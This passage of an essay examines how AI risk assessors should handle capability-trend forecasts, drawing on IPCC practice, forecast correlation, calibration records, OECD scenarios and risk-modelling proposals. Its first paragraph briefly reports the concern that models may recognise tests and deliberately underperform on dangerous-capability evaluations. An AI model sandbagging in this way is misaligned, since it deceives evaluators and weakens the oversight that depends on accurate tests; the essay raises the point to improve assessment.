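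Developers can also train models for the test. Models sometimes memorise answers that appeared in their training data, which makes them look too strong, and according to Bengio and colleagues most developers neither track nor disclose this. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI adds that models may recognise when someone is testing them and could temporarily perform worse on tests of dangerous abilities. This deliberate underperformance would make them look too weak. Assessors should correct the central estimate for any such error whose direction and size they know, and widen the forecast's range only for the part whose direction is unknown.

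Keeping test questions private prevents memorisation but does not make a test resemble real work. FrontierMath, for example, is a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians checked and that its makers did not publish. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, an AI agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality. In another, experienced programmers believed that AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in those studies, so the size of the effect is out of date, but the reason for it, that a benchmark score leaves out part of the job, still applies.

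### What a second estimate is worth

Leading AI models share data and methods. Most use the transformer, a design that helps a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and developers take much of their training text from the internet. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts 59 notable models from US institutions in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. A regression across dozens of models may therefore cover only a few ways of building one. This is partly an advantage for predicting the next model, because its developer will probably use the same methods. It becomes a weakness when methods change, because no model in the sample shows what the new method can do.

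Shared methods also limit how much an assessor gains from a second forecast. Suppose two forecasts have the same standard deviation, σ, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

(σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²)/4

so its standard deviation is

σ√((1 + ρ)/2)

In the earlier example, with σ at 6 months and both forecasts centred on 12 months, the results are:

| Correlation of errors, ρ | Combined standard deviation | Reduction | Chance of crossing within 6 months |
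|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 months | 29% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 5.2 months | 13% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 5.7 months | 5% | 15% |
| 1 | 6.0 months | 0% | 16% |

If ρ is 0.8, an assessor who treats the forecasts as independent will report about half the true chance of an early crossing. More forecasts of the same kind would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair, even a thousand would reduce the standard deviation by at most 11%.

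An independent forecast is useful even when it is crude. Suppose its standard deviation is 18 months, three times that of the trend. Combining the two, weighted by precision, gives a standard deviation 5% lower than the trend's alone. Adding a forecast as precise as the trend, with a ρ of 0.8, gives exactly the same reduction. A rough direct test can therefore be as useful as a second, more precise index. Two indices that score the same models on overlapping benchmarks probably have a high ρ, while a laboratory trial can go wrong for different reasons. Assessors would have to estimate ρ from past errors or judge it, as climate scientists had to.

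### Weight that forecasts can earn

The outcomes of capability forecasts are known within months, so forecasters can measure how overconfident they are. If a group has published 90% ranges for 20 results that are now known, about two results should fall outside their ranges. If six do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because accurate 90% ranges would produce six or more misses only about 1% of the time. For a bell curve, widening a range that contains only 70% of outcomes so that it contains 90% means making the standard deviation about 1.6 times as large.

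That discount factor of 1.6 is based on a track record instead of a judgement. The WCRP team had no such record when it chose a width of 0.6 for its emergent constraints. A group of AI forecasters could reduce the discount if its later ranges did better, since keeping a large discount on a method that repeatedly predicts well would waste information.

However, the record may be weaker evidence than it seems. One surprise, such as the arrival of reasoning models, can spoil several forecasts of the same index over overlapping periods, so twenty such forecasts don't amount to twenty separate tests. Good forecasts six months ahead are also weak evidence of accuracy three years ahead, and predicting an index well is different from predicting harm. A good record can therefore justify a smaller discount only for the quantity and time span that forecasters have tested.

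### When the trend is the best evidence available

The WCRP team could set most emergent constraints aside because it had three other lines of evidence. AI assessors often have much less evidence to draw on. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says the risk that private actors will use AI to cause a pandemic is poorly understood, even though studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents. On whether AI will speed up its own development, Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records.

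Expert judgement has also been far off. In a Forecasting Research Institute study reported by Bengio and colleagues, experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts the best FrontierMath score in 2026 at 88%. The two figures may cover different sets of problems, but they suggest that AI passed the level expected for 2030 about four years early. Expert opinion is therefore not a safe default for an assessor who distrusts a fitted trend, although this case doesn't prove that the trend would have done better.

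The weakness of other evidence is a good reason to keep the scaling trend in the assessment, but it doesn't make the trend more accurate. If the trend supplies nearly all the evidence, little else can correct its errors in the final forecast, so a realistic uncertainty range matters more than it did in the climate assessments. Widening that range is therefore safer than leaving the trend out. Without the trend, readers might also assume that no threshold is near, though a lack of evidence doesn't support any date.

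### The cost of waiting for agreement

The IPCC publishes a full assessment roughly every five years. In that time, a task length that doubles every seven months grows about 380-fold. In *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) compare existing scientific panels and conclude that AI needs faster reporting than those panels have developed so far.

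Even reports written more quickly soon go out of date. At the July 2026 launch of the *Preliminary Report* by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a speaker said the members had written it in about a month and a half, and that its figures, which ran up to May, already felt old, according to a United Nations transcript. According to the report, top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The panel's next report is due to inform a meeting in May 2027. The leaders of the International AI Safety Report had the same problem after their first edition and published an update within the year, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

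Both groups describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for clear evidence, it may come too late to use.

This objection applies more to slow procedures than to discounting, because an assessor can widen a forecast on the day it comes out. But experts can spend months arguing about the correct width. In the example, with a standard deviation of 5 months, a developer has 3.8 months before the chance of a crossing reaches 5%. With a standard deviation of 6 months, it has 2.1. A committee that took four months to choose between the two figures would run out of time in either case. It would do better to publish the wider forecast at once and revise it later.

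### How AI assessments treat trends now

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is the work of more than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. It states most trends as conditionals. For example, if the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, it could reach several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. For the broader outlook, the report uses four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a historical parallel.

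| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that can handle longer tasks | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computing power of chips over five decades |
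| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and say experts disagree on which is most likely. They attach no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether acceleration has a 5% or a 40% chance. Experts disagreed about climate sensitivity too, but AR6 still gave 66% and 90% ranges and noted its lower confidence in the upper end. Unlike a single range, though, scenarios show why the outcomes differ. A shortage of energy or data leads to a different future than AI that automates research, and assessors can watch for each. The principles in the UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* also require the report to acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

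Some of the numbers are hard to use because they lack explicit ranges. Bengio and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. They then suggest that progress at the upper end of this range could cut it by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. But over four years, a factor of 6 a year would cut it by a factor of about 1,300. A reduction of 10 to 100 fits the lower and middle rates, since a factor of 2 a year gives 16 over the same period and a factor of 3 gives 81.

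*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The model should trace each step from the source of danger to the harm, estimate the harm's likelihood and severity, and account for dependencies between the steps. For example, suppose each of two safeguards fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail against one attack in a hundred. If half the attacks that defeat the first also defeat the second, both fail against one in twenty.

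Touzet and colleagues also want experts to give estimates through a structured process that checks their calibration, and want developers to update the risk model as new tests and incidents come in. Under one arrangement they describe, independent experts would audit the model and regulators would compare its results with a level of risk set in advance. This approach would apply the discount where the uncertainty is greatest. An assessor might trust a trend in benchmark scores for the next year but be very unsure how those scores translate into successful attacks, and widening only the trend's uncertainty range would hide that second uncertainty.

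*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and aerospace. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, write down their assumptions, and reconcile theory, test results and other assessments into one estimate. Broad bands avoid false precision, but they show some effects of a discount and hide others. With bands of 1–10% and 10–100%, the change from 2% to 16% in the example would move the risk up a band, but a change from 2% to 9% would not, even though the risk would have more than quadrupled.

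### Proposals to borrow from the IPCC

Several people have suggested that AI assessment should learn from climate science. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2024) uses the climate experience to argue that a shared scientific picture is an important first step towards collective action. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, proposes that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, try a process modelled on the IPCC's, with a standing working group, a special paper track, and debates and surveys of researchers. Bommasani regards the International AI Safety Report as the best synthesis of the evidence but thinks forming a consensus is a separate job.

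The August 2024 forum post *AIS terminology proposal* recommends that AI safety researchers use the IPCC's probability terms and print the numbers beside them. On that scale, a crossing within six months is "extremely unlikely" (below 5%) under the original forecast of 2%, but only "unlikely" (below 33%) under the discounted forecast of 16%. Printing the 2% and 16% as well would help, since many readers misjudge the words.

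Bommasani acknowledges that seeking consensus can lead the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. The IPCC avoided this fault with emergent constraints, because the uncertainty it added left more room for a high climate sensitivity. These proposals borrow the IPCC's organisation and vocabulary, but none sets out a procedure for AI like the one the WCRP and IPCC teams applied to emergent constraints, in which assessors decide whether a fitted relation counts as a separate line of evidence and how much to widen its uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues come closest when they call for research to validate the step from laboratory scores to real-world risk, which would give assessors data for deciding how much uncertainty to add.
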